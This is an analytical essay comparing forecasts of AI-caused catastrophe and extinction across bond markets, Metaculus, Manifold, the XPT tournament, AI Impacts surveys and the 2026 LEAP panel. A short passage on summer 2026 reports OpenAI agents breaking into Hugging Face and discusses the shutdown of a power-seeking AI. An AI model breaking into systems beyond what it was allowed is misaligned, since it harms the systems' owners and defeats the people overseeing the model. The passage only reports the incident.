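For a fuller estimate, Chow and colleagues used AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive. In her forecast, the yearly probability of arrival rises from 2% in the 2020s to 4% by the 2040s. They assumed that such an AI would cause extinction in 15% of cases and growth of 30% a year in the rest. With these inputs, the model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

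| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (roughly Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues found that real rates had never exceeded 5% in their data, which go back to 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and that prices did not imply a high probability of it even within 30 to 50. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise. The researchers estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone.

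That conclusion concerns when AI will transform the economy, and it doesn't apply well to extinction. In the model, raising the share of cases that end in extinction from 0% to 100% raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A dollar repaid in 2050 is worth nothing to people who have died and very little to people who have become extremely rich, so it is hard to infer from interest rates which outcome investors expect.

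It would also barely register the extinction forecasts on Manifold. If the chance of extinction within T years is P, a lender who wants to break even needs an extra yearly return x such that

(1 − P) × e^(xT) = 1, or x = −ln(1 − P)/T.

Manifold's 2025 prices of 12% for extinction by 2060 and 14% by 2100 imply annual risks of less than 0.4% and about 0.2%. If investors fully believed these prices, fear of extinction would raise real interest rates by about the same number of percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements. During 2022, the US 30-year real rate rose two points, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. For fear of death alone to add three points to a 30-year rate, investors would need to put the chance of extinction within 30 years at about 59%.

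There is also no direct evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates had tended to come before faster growth in four countries, but they found essentially no research on extinction. They instead cite studies of individuals, such as one showing that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives there. Although a higher chance of extinction should raise rates, a higher chance of a disaster that most people survive, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity, may lower them, because frightened people save more for the hard times ahead.

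### The trader who expects to die

Yudkowsky objected that a market can't reflect a belief that nobody profits from acting on. Suppose a trader knows that everyone will die in 2030. She can stop saving for retirement, but she profits from betting against government bonds only if other investors come to share her fear and push rates up while she still has time to spend the money. Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely, because people rarely agree years in advance about what is going to happen. A professional trader who bets on doom also risks embarrassment and probably her job if she is wrong, and she won't be alive to benefit if she is right. On this view, low rates in 2022 meant only that traders expected no general panic in the next few years.

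He also doubted that anyone could predict how bonds would respond. Someone who foresaw the COVID-19 pandemic might have predicted the fall in share prices, but probably not the steeper rise that followed.

Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this. They conceded that the market might never correct itself if an AI killed everyone overnight, but thought this objection required both a very sudden takeover and traders with little foresight. They also noted that borrowing, like Caplan's advance payment to Yudkowsky, gives the pessimist her money before the disaster and doesn't require anyone else to change their mind.

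Few lenders will give someone who expects doom an unsecured loan that falls due in fifteen years or more. Large institutions could sell their long-term bonds, but a pension fund can hardly tell its members that it has stopped planning for 2045, and regulations require many other bondholders to keep government debt. A fund manager who expects doom can spend her own savings, but they are too small to move the market.

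Yudkowsky's objection is convincing if extinction is sudden but much weaker otherwise. If AI first brought several years of very fast growth, or a series of wars and terrorist attacks, as one participant in the discussion thought likely, rates could move while traders were still alive to collect. The low rates of 2022 were therefore reasonable evidence that investors didn't foresee an AI boom. They may have been wrong, since Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system, November 2030, now falls within the ten years that low rates supposedly ruled out. Passing Metaculus's test is, however, much less than producing growth of 30% a year. On whether AI will kill everyone, the bond market has the same payout problem as Dillard's market on Manifold, and any views on extinction would be hard to separate from everything else that moves interest rates.

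## How the forecasts moved from 2018 to 2026

Besiroglu opened the first Ragnarök questions in October 2018 and reported results a year later in *Ragnarök series* (2019). At that time the Metaculus community put the chance that AI would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100 at 7.3%, according to *Forecasting thread existential risk*. Multiplying the forecasts on the three main questions gives 2.7% for early 2021, 7.5% for October 2024 and 2.2% for August 2025. The apparent trend depends on the years compared, since the estimate nearly tripled from 2021 to 2024 but fell by more than two thirds from 2019 to 2025.

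The dates in the table are approximate because the content of an archived Metaculus page can be much older than its archive date. For instance, a copy of Besiroglu's population question archived in June 2026 lists news articles from October 2025. The number of forecasters, shown in brackets, is a better guide to chronological order because it grows over time. The early 2021 row gives the number of forecasts instead. The weighted figures come from the retired Metaculus Prediction.

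| Date | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, if so | 95% die, if so | Near-extinction from AI | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | | | | 7.3% | |
| Early 2021 | 24% (238) | 22% (244) | 51% (155) | 2.7% | AI catastrophe, weighted: 3.99% |
| June 2022 | | | | | AI catastrophe, weighted: 3.06% |
| September 2023 | | | | | AI catastrophe, weighted: 6.16%. Yudkowsky's market: 21% |
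| September 2024 | | 35% (368) | 65% | | |
| October 2024 | 30% (347) | 37% | 68% (226) | 7.5% | |
| Late 2024 | 30% (351) | 36.9% (380) | 57% (230), then 45% (241) | 6.3%, then 5.0% | |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% | Yudkowsky's market: 13% |
| August 2025 | 35% (398) | 28% (410) | 22% | 2.2% | |
| October to November 2025 | 35% (413) | 27% (433) | 30% (309) | 2.8% | |
| June 2026 | | 25% (468) | | | Dillard's market for 2100: 14% |

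### What rose and what fell

Between early 2021 and October 2024, all three answers went up. The chance of any catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.25, AI's share by 1.68, and the chance that an AI catastrophe kills 95% of people by 1.33. Together they raised the figure for near-extinction by

1.25 × 1.68 × 1.33 ≈ 2.8.

AI's share was the largest of the three factors and accounts for about half the rise on a logarithmic scale.

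Over the next ten months, the three answers changed by factors of 1.17, 0.76 and 0.32, and the last change caused nearly all of the fall in the overall forecast. The August 2025 result was 2.2%. It would have been 6.7% if forecasters had kept only their answer on how deadly an AI catastrophe would be unchanged, at 68%, and 2.8% if they had kept only AI's share unchanged, at 37%.

The Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe of any size has been steadier. It was 5.3% in early 2021, 11% in October 2024, 13% in early 2025 and 9.8% in August 2025. Compared with early 2021, Metaculus users in August 2025 thought an AI catastrophe was nearly twice as likely, but that such a catastrophe was less than half as likely to kill almost everyone. Other Metaculus forecasts are consistent with this. The forecast for a large AI malfunction also rose during 2025. The forecast chance of a good outcome fell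 from 65% in early 2021 to 50% in October 2025 on *Will there be a positive transition to a world* (2020), a question about the arrival of AI radically smarter than humans. That question had 451 forecasters in October 2025, and a bad outcome on it need not involve mass death.

Forecasts on Question 578, which covers extinction from any cause, did not follow these movements. The median was 1% in July 2019, 2% in September 2020, and 1% in both early 2021 and January 2025. The chain gave 2.7% for near-extinction from AI in early 2021 and about 6.6% in January 2025.

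### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the CAIS statement on extinction followed in May 2023. Only the weighted series has figures from shortly before and after these events. In that series, Besiroglu put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3.06% in June 2022 and 6.16% in September 2023. The increase looks like a reaction to the news.

The rise mostly reflected worry about AI, with some extra worry about war. The forecast for nuclear war rose by half, from 1.87% to 2.86%, but the one for biotechnology fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. If forecasters had become gloomier in general, or if Metaculus had changed its weighting, the biotechnology forecast should have risen too.

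However, an earlier change on the same list is hard to reconcile with the idea that these forecasts follow headlines. In the first version of Besiroglu's table, from early 2021, the figure for nuclear war was 4.18%. By June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it had fallen by more than half. Besiroglu had opened the questions on natural pandemics and "other risks" in the meantime, so some forecasters may have moved probability from the older causes to the new ones, but that shift should hardly have outweighed the effect of a war involving a nuclear power.

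The size of the rise in the AI forecasts is also uncertain. In the table, the near-extinction forecast more than doubled, from 1.56% to 3.39%. But Besiroglu's essay gave 2.6% only ten days after the 1.56% figure, and the rise from 2.6% is 30%. We have no figures between June 2022 and September 2023, so we also can't tell whether the increase came before or after ChatGPT.

The evidence from Yudkowsky's market is inconclusive. Its price fell from 21% in September 2023 to 13% in early 2025, when AI's share on Metaculus was at its highest. The passage of time explains about half of that fall, because the market covers only the years to 2030. Traders may also have come to expect the danger later, which would lower a price for 2030 without changing a forecast for 2100.

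### Four more forecasters and eleven points

*Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post from early 2025 that compared Metaculus with Manifold, found the forecasts contradictory but argued that a significant change in a prediction means something important has happened. The near-extinction question is a counterexample. Its median on Metaculus was 68% in October 2024, when it had 226 forecasters, and 57% when it had 230.

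The extra weight on recent forecasts makes this possible. With the nth-oldest forecast weighted in proportion to e^√n, the oldest m of N forecasts carry roughly this fraction of the total:

(√m − 1) e^√m / ((√N − 1) e^√N).

With m = 226 and N = 230, the oldest 226 forecasts carry 87% of the weight and the newest four carry 13%. If all four were low, the median would move to the old 42nd percentile. Later that year the middle half of the forecasts ran from 13% to 86%, an average of about a point and a half per percentile. At that spacing, the median would fall by about 11 points. The exact match with the real drop is luck, but four people could have caused the drop without any news.

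The mean also fell, from 60.0% to 55.5%. Even if four new forecasters had all entered the minimum, an ordinary average would have fallen only to 59%. Either Metaculus's displayed mean also gives more weight to recent forecasts, or some of the earlier forecasters had lowered their estimates.

Over a longer period, newcomers can come to carry almost all the weight on a question. Between late 2024 and October 2025, the near-extinction question went from 241 forecasters to 299, and its median fell from 45% to about 25%. If none of the original 241 had revised their forecasts, the 58 newcomers would have carried 85% of the weight. On the question about AI's share, 30 people joined between the winter and August 2025, and on the same assumption they would have carried 55%. By June 2026, that question had 468 forecasters, and the oldest 244 forecasts carried less than 0.2% of the weight.

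Forecasters who return and revise an earlier forecast also count as recent, so these percentages are upper limits on newcomers' contribution. But even a fall of 20 points could have happened without anyone changing their mind.

In the winter of 2024–25, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts of AI's share ran from 15% to 75%. By August 2025, it ran from 13% to 54%, so the top of the range had fallen 21 points and the bottom only two. The question may have first attracted people who were already alarmed about AI and later drawn a more typical group, or the most alarmed forecasters may have moderated their views.

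Such ranges warrant caution, though. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts on the population question ran from 15% to 67% with 394 forecasters, and from 10% to 60% with 398. The median was 35% both times.

Other causes' shares also fell. At some point after December 2021, the shares of all seven causes added up to 132%, with AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30% and biotechnology at 27%. By August 2025, those three had fallen to 28%, 22% and 23%, and the total to about 115%. AI went from 26% of the total to 24%. Much of the fall in AI's share may therefore have had nothing to do with AI, since forecasters seem to have lowered a set of answers that added up to too much.

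### Changes to the site

Metaculus changed its platform while the forecasts were falling. It retired the weighted prediction in November 2024 and announced changes to its automatic withdrawal of old forecasts in June 2025. At some point between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025, it also began to display a "spot scoring time" on each question, the time at which users' forecasts count for one type of score.

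None of these is a likely cause. The spot scoring time for the question on AI's share is 14 October 2018, the day after the question opened, so nothing a user entered in 2025 could affect that score. Automatic withdrawal is so slow on questions this long that the first forecasts of AI's share would lapse only around the end of November 2026, and the first forecasts on the near-extinction question in February 2027. By then they will carry almost no weight.

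A change in the way Metaculus combines forecasts is harder to rule out, but it should also have affected related questions, and those moved by less than two percentage points. Between September 2024 and the summer of 2025, Metaculus's forecast that a biological catastrophe would kill 95% of people went from 8% to 7%, nanotechnology's share of catastrophes went from 3% to 2%, and the deadliness of "other risks" went from 22% to 23.9%. Over that period, the deadliness of an AI catastrophe fell from 68% to 22%. A new formula could matter more on a question that divides forecasters so deeply, but the fall was under way before the end of 2024, and the population forecast rose over the same months.

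### Did AGI dates move with the risk?

Forecasters who expect AGI later have some reason to expect fewer AI catastrophes by 2100, because AI would have fewer years to cause one and people would have more time to prepare. Metaculus has one question on the date of the first general AI system and another on the date of the first "weakly general" one.

| Date | Median for the first general AI system | Median for weakly general AI | AI's share of catastrophes |
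|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | | 40% |
| August 2025 | | April 2027 | 28% |
| June to July 2026 | February 2033 | August 2028 | 25% |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 | |

From early 2025 to mid-2026, the forecasts changed as we would expect from this reasoning. The forecast date for AGI moved nearly three years later, and AI's share of the risk fell by 15 percentage points.

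The dates can't explain most of that fall, however. Suppose we take the answers of November 2025 to question 12840, on the risk for each period in which AGI might arrive, and change only the arrival dates. The total risk comes to 35% with the dates of February 2025 and 30% with those of June 2026, a reduction of about one seventh. If the risk of an AI catastrophe fell by a seventh and the other dangers stayed the same, AI's share would go from 40% to

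(0.40 × 6/7) / (0.40 × 6/7 + 0.60) ≈ 0.36.

AI's share went to 25%. The order of events is also awkward, because the share fell twelve points in the months before August 2025, but only three between then and July 2026, when the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later.

Forecasts of when an AI catastrophe would happen, if one does, hardly moved, although they ought to track AGI dates most closely of all. The Metaculus median was June 2036 in December 2024, with 161 forecasters. With 164 forecasters, it was April 2036 at one time and October 2036 at another. In early 2025, *Probability of AI caused disaster* noted that the median had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year, and suggested that this was partly due to a shortage of new predictions. That seems right, since only three people joined in the ten months to October 2025.

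By contrast, the question on the first general AI system had about 1,800 forecasters in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, so someone revises a forecast whenever there is news about AI. The median for the timing of a catastrophe may only reflect what a few people thought years ago. Readers who compare the two dates could therefore mistake a change in the gap between AGI and catastrophe for a considered opinion, when only the AGI date is being kept up to date.

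### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced pauses in some of its training in August and again in September. These events could plausibly have moved the forecasts, but the 25% figure for AI's share and the 14% on Dillard's market are both from June, too early to reflect any effect.

Between June and October 2026, the Metaculus median date for the first general AI system moved more than two years earlier, to November 2030. Break-ins organised by AI agents may have contributed, because they were evidence of ability as well as of danger, but developers also released stronger systems in those months.

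The only extinction forecast that postdates the incidents put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1% in October 2026, no higher than a year earlier. This is only weak evidence that nobody became more worried, because the forecast is a median, and it would still be 1% if the most pessimistic third of the forecasters had gone from 10% to 50%.

McCaslin and colleagues' multipliers suggest that the shutdown of a power-seeking AI would raise superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 2.4 and worried experts' by a factor of 1.4. It is debatable whether the break-in was such a case, but even a forecaster who thinks it was would raise a 1% estimate only to between 1.4% and 2.4%. The question had earlier moved between 1% and 7% without any comparable event, so a change of this size would be indistinguishable from its usual fluctuations.

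AI's share of catastrophes is a more sensitive measure. If the risk of an AI catastrophe rose by the same factors and other risks stayed the same, the share would rise from 25% in June to 32% with the experts' factor and 44% with the superforecasters'. But a later figure in that range would still be hard to interpret, because the share has moved by as much as twelve points in a few months, possibly mainly because different people were forecasting.

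Metastable's *Markets by Metastable* includes a side market on whether Yudkowsky's market will be above 21% in the third quarter of 2026. If traders' estimate of the yearly risk had stayed constant since September 2023, the price of Yudkowsky's market would have fallen from 21% to about 12% by August 2026, because less time remained before 2030. For the price to be above 21% again, traders would have to think AI is almost twice as likely to wipe out humanity in any given year as they thought in 2023.

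## Comparison with researcher surveys and superforecaster tournaments

Users of Metaculus and Manifold choose which questions to answer and how long to think about them. FRI had more control over both in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields relevant to existential risk, including AI, and asked each to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. Participants revised their forecasts and written arguments in teams over four stages. FRI rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

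FRI defined a catastrophe much as Besiroglu does, as more than 10% of people dying within five years, and counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.01% and the experts' was 0.35%. The experts' median for catastrophe was therefore 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but less than six times for 2100.

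Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. In their written arguments, the teams focused on how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the extinction threshold, and that two million people live in the Sahara. Another argued that remote tribes, like raccoons, would pose too little threat to be worth exterminating.

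The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Rewarding forecasts nobody can check in time

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. For questions about years after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on their separate predictions of what other superforecasters and experts would say.

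Because participants give their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what others will say, someone who believes the risk is 30% and expects everyone else to say 2% can report both figures honestly. But separating the answers also means the score doesn't directly reward care over participants' own forecasts, which are the ones people quote.

The participants who guessed best also tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this score gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

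The scoring could by itself make the best judges appear to worry least, because people tend to assume that others think roughly as they do. If the superforecasters' median is 0.4%, someone who puts the risk at 0.3% and guesses that others agree will score well, while someone who puts it at 20% and guesses that others say 5% will score badly, regardless of how dangerous AI is. The superforecasters' lead over the experts also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

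### Why the groups stayed apart

Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but yielded little after the first couple of weeks. He thought FRI had spread the discussion over too many questions rather than concentrating it on how soon AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would surpass human ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

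Other participants complained that some forecasters made little effort. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. These anecdotes come from a handful of people, but they make it less surprising that the arguments persuaded so few.

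McCluskey guessed that different views of how powerful AI would be this century explained about half of the disagreement over its impact. FRI's post-tournament survey allows a rough check of this guess.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
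| By 2100, if AI transforms the economy by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AI transforms the economy by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

(The test for transforming the economy is that world output exceeds its previous annual record by more than 15%.)

On a logarithmic scale, the gap in the third row is half the gap in the first, which fits McCluskey's guess. But the later rows come from a question about human extinction that did not name AI as the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%, so asking them to assume AGI may have changed their estimates by much less than the apparent rise from 0.225% to 1%.

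*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) debate between worried experts and sceptics, in which neither side changed its views much either. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the XPT's two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

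### What published AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Unlike the XPT's participants, respondents don't work in teams or spend months revising their answers.

In 2022, 738 of about 4,271 researchers replied to the survey, a response rate of 17%. When asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. Of these, 1,321 answered a question with no deadline about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views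 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

AI Impacts collected the next set of answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

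AI Impacts worded that question three ways, and 1,489 people answered in total. Across all three wordings, the mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a chance of at least 25%. The Czech site SMARTmania reports the same median of 10% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less. The middle half of the answers therefore ran from 1% to 25%.

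The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed, because the mean rose by only about two points. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median a lot. If 49% of them say 10% or more and many of the rest say 5%, the median can be 5%, but it becomes 10% if two more people in a hundred raise their answers to at least 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did across the three wordings.

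The wording led to inconsistent estimates in 2023. A separate group of 661 researchers gave a median 10% chance that humanity's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, twice the 5% for the same outcome from AI advances in general. The general estimate should have been at least as high, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. This may be the conjunction fallacy that jack blamed for the mismatched extinction prices on Manifold.

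AI Impacts found a bigger inconsistency on dates. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, 56 years later, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Given that gap between answers about nearly the same milestone, a difference of a few points between the researchers' extinction figures and somebody else's doesn't mean much.

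### Who answers the surveys

In 2023, AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because many were written from the perspective of people who already regard AI as an existential threat.

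A simple calculation shows how much such refusals could matter. In the 2024 survey, 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Suppose researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If s is their true share among all those invited, then

2s / (2s + 1 − s) = 0.51,

and s is about 34%. The median would then fall below 10%, and the headline might be 5% again.

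The survey could also understate how worried researchers are. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. But those researchers may not be more worried than the rest, since some people choose such jobs because they expect AI to go well.

AI researchers can appear far less worried when they are asked a different question. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they are not very concerned about it. Only 3% named existential risk when the team asked an open question about their main worry, Portfolio reports. This finding is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about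 disinformation from day to day.

### The expert panel of 2026

The FRI panel that forecast harmful AI events in May and June 2026 is a standing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Besides AI experts, it includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The same round included a question on AI catastrophe that used the XPT's threshold. FRI's published highlights don't include a forecast of extinction.

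The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is close to the 2.13% in the XPT, despite the release of ChatGPT and nearly four years of rapid progress in between. The experts' figure is less than half the 12% of 2022, but this doesn't mean experts have become less worried, because FRI surveyed different people. The XPT's experts had signed up for months of debate about existential risk, which many effective altruists treat as a priority, and 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A panel on AI in general probably attracts a broader group.

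The LEAP experts also made forecasts for different rates of AI progress. Their median forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the chance rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%.

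Samotsvety's 2024 estimate of 9.7% is about as high as the LEAP experts' estimate under rapid progress, but it covers a much smaller disaster. FRI's threshold is about 800 million deaths, whereas one Samotsvety member based an estimate on a threshold of one million.

### The figures side by side

The table matches each estimate with the platform forecast closest to it in outcome and date. The XPT's expert estimates come from experts in all fields for the any-cause questions, but only from AI experts for the AI questions.

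| Outcome | Survey or tournament | Superforecasters | Experts or researchers | Closest platform forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | XPT, October 2022 | 9% | 20% | Metaculus: 24%, early 2021 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | XPT, October 2022 | 2.13% | 12% | Ragnarök chain: 5.3%, early 2021. Besiroglu's weighted figure: 3.06%, June 2022 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | LEAP, May–June 2026 | 2.4% | 5% | Ragnarök chain: 8.8%, June 2026 |
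| AI catastrophe by 2030 | LEAP, May–June 2026 | 0.1% | 0.3% | Manifold, 5% of humans dead within three months: 5%, March 2025 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | XPT, October 2022 | 1% | 6% | Metaculus question 578: 1%, early 2021 |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | XPT, October 2022 | 0.38% | 3% | Metaculus question 27035: 1%, January 2025 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | AI Impacts, 2023 | | 5% | |
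| Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | AI Impacts, December 2024 | | 10% | Metaculus question 12840, combined with AGI dates: 35%, early 2025 |
| A million deaths from AI within about ten years | Samotsvety, 2024 | 9.7% | | |

(The 8.8% multiplies AI's 25% share in June 2026 by the 35% chance of any catastrophe from the previous autumn. Metaculus has no usable figure on question 12840 for 2023, and the Manifold markets on a million deaths either exclude misuse or count financial damage as well.)

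Metaculus users and superforecasters give the same probability of extinction from any cause, but their forecasts differ more for extinction from AI alone. Metaculus question 27035 stood at 1% in January 2025, roughly midway in proportional terms between the superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts. By that October it was at 2%, closer to the experts. In June 2026, Dillard's market on Manifold put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 14%, more than four times the AI experts' median and even further above the superforecasters'.

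In early 2021, the Ragnarök chain's estimate for AI catastrophe was between those of the XPT's experts and superforecasters, and slightly closer to the experts'. By August 2025 it was 9.8%, much closer to the experts' estimate. That is nearly twice the figure from the 2026 panel's experts and more than three times the figure from its superforecasters. Besiroglu's weighted forecast, by contrast, was much closer to the XPT superforecasters' estimate, at 3.06% in June 2022, the month the XPT began. This is what one would expect if people with good records on Metaculus think like those with good records elsewhere, though the forecast's extremising step could account for some of the resemblance.

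Metaculus users also expect an AI catastrophe sooner than the LEAP experts do. In the experts' forecasts, 40% of the century's risk comes by 2050, and 6% by 2030. On Besiroglu's timing question, which has only 164 forecasters, three quarters of the probability comes before the end of 2051 and a quarter before September 2029. Taking three quarters of the 8.8% gives about a 6.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by mid-century, more than three times the experts' 2%.

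The comparison also depends on whether means or medians are used. The mean on question 27035 was 19.1% in January 2025, almost the same as the researchers' 18.3% from the month before, although the medians were 1% on Metaculus and 10% among the researchers. The two figures are for different outcomes, so the match is partly luck. The researchers' answers were also spread more evenly than those of the divided Metaculus crowd. The mean for the XPT's participants, converted from annual risks, was about 9%. Manifold's 14%, a price that weights opinions by money, looks less extreme beside these means.

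### Why the crowds land where they do

The Ragnarök and FRI questions define a catastrophe in nearly the same way, so the definitions don't explain why the Ragnarök figures are higher. Besiroglu's definition is if anything harder to meet, because he requires a net fall in population and births offset some of the deaths. Multiplying medians doesn't explain the gap either. The ratio of the Metaculus figure to the superforecasters' was about 2.7 (24 to 9) for any catastrophe, where Metaculus and the XPT each used a single question, and 2.5 for AI catastrophe, where the Metaculus figure requires multiplication.

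Those two ratios are close because the groups agree about AI's share of the danger. The superforecasters' 2.13% for AI is 24% of their total, and Metaculus users put AI's share at 22% in early 2021. Applying the Metaculus share to the superforecasters' total of 9% gives 2%. Metaculus users were much more pessimistic than the superforecasters about catastrophes in general, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so their high Ragnarök figure for AI is not evidence that they shared the experts' view of AI in particular.

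Differences in the outcomes being forecast matter more in the comparison with researcher surveys. AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is broader than extinction alone, and set no deadline, so their 10% can't be compared with the 1% on question 27035. The closest Metaculus equivalent is question 12840, on existential catastrophe, where the forecast is more than three times the researchers' figure, so platform forecasts are not always lower than those of AI researchers.

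Self-selection fits the Ragnarök gap better. Metaculus users can ignore that series, whereas the XPT's participants had assigned questions. Assigning questions wouldn't remove the bias from choosing to enter the tournament, but it should reduce the bias on each question. Other surveys show how large the effect can be. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience that had come to hear about the risk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. AI researchers had given 5% on the question from which the audience's was adapted. The audience's version added the word "unimpeded" and was asked more than two years later, so self-selection doesn't account for all of the tenfold gap.

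Selection should affect question 578 less because it is busier. Consistent with this, Metaculus matches the superforecasters in the table on extinction from any cause but not on catastrophe.

Forecasters may also have stayed near numbers they saw in the question text. The XPT's material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median of 3% is close to that. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others treated the published estimates of around 10% as the most pessimistic view they could respectably hold. But the superforecasters read the same list and answered 0.38%. The background text of Metaculus question 578 mentions a poll with a median of 19%, yet Metaculus users forecast about 1%. Numbers in the text can't explain why those two groups' forecasts are so low, although they may have kept some of the worried experts from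 going higher. Metaculus users also see the community prediction, which is a stronger anchor.

The remaining possible explanation for the agreement on 1% is that the two groups share members. Some superforecasters probably forecast on Metaculus too, and the more who do, the less independent the two forecasts are. But an overlap large enough to produce that agreement should also have brought the two forecasts of catastrophe from any cause closer together than 24% and 9%, unless the shared members answered question 578 and skipped the Ragnarök series.

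## Whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to extinction forecasts

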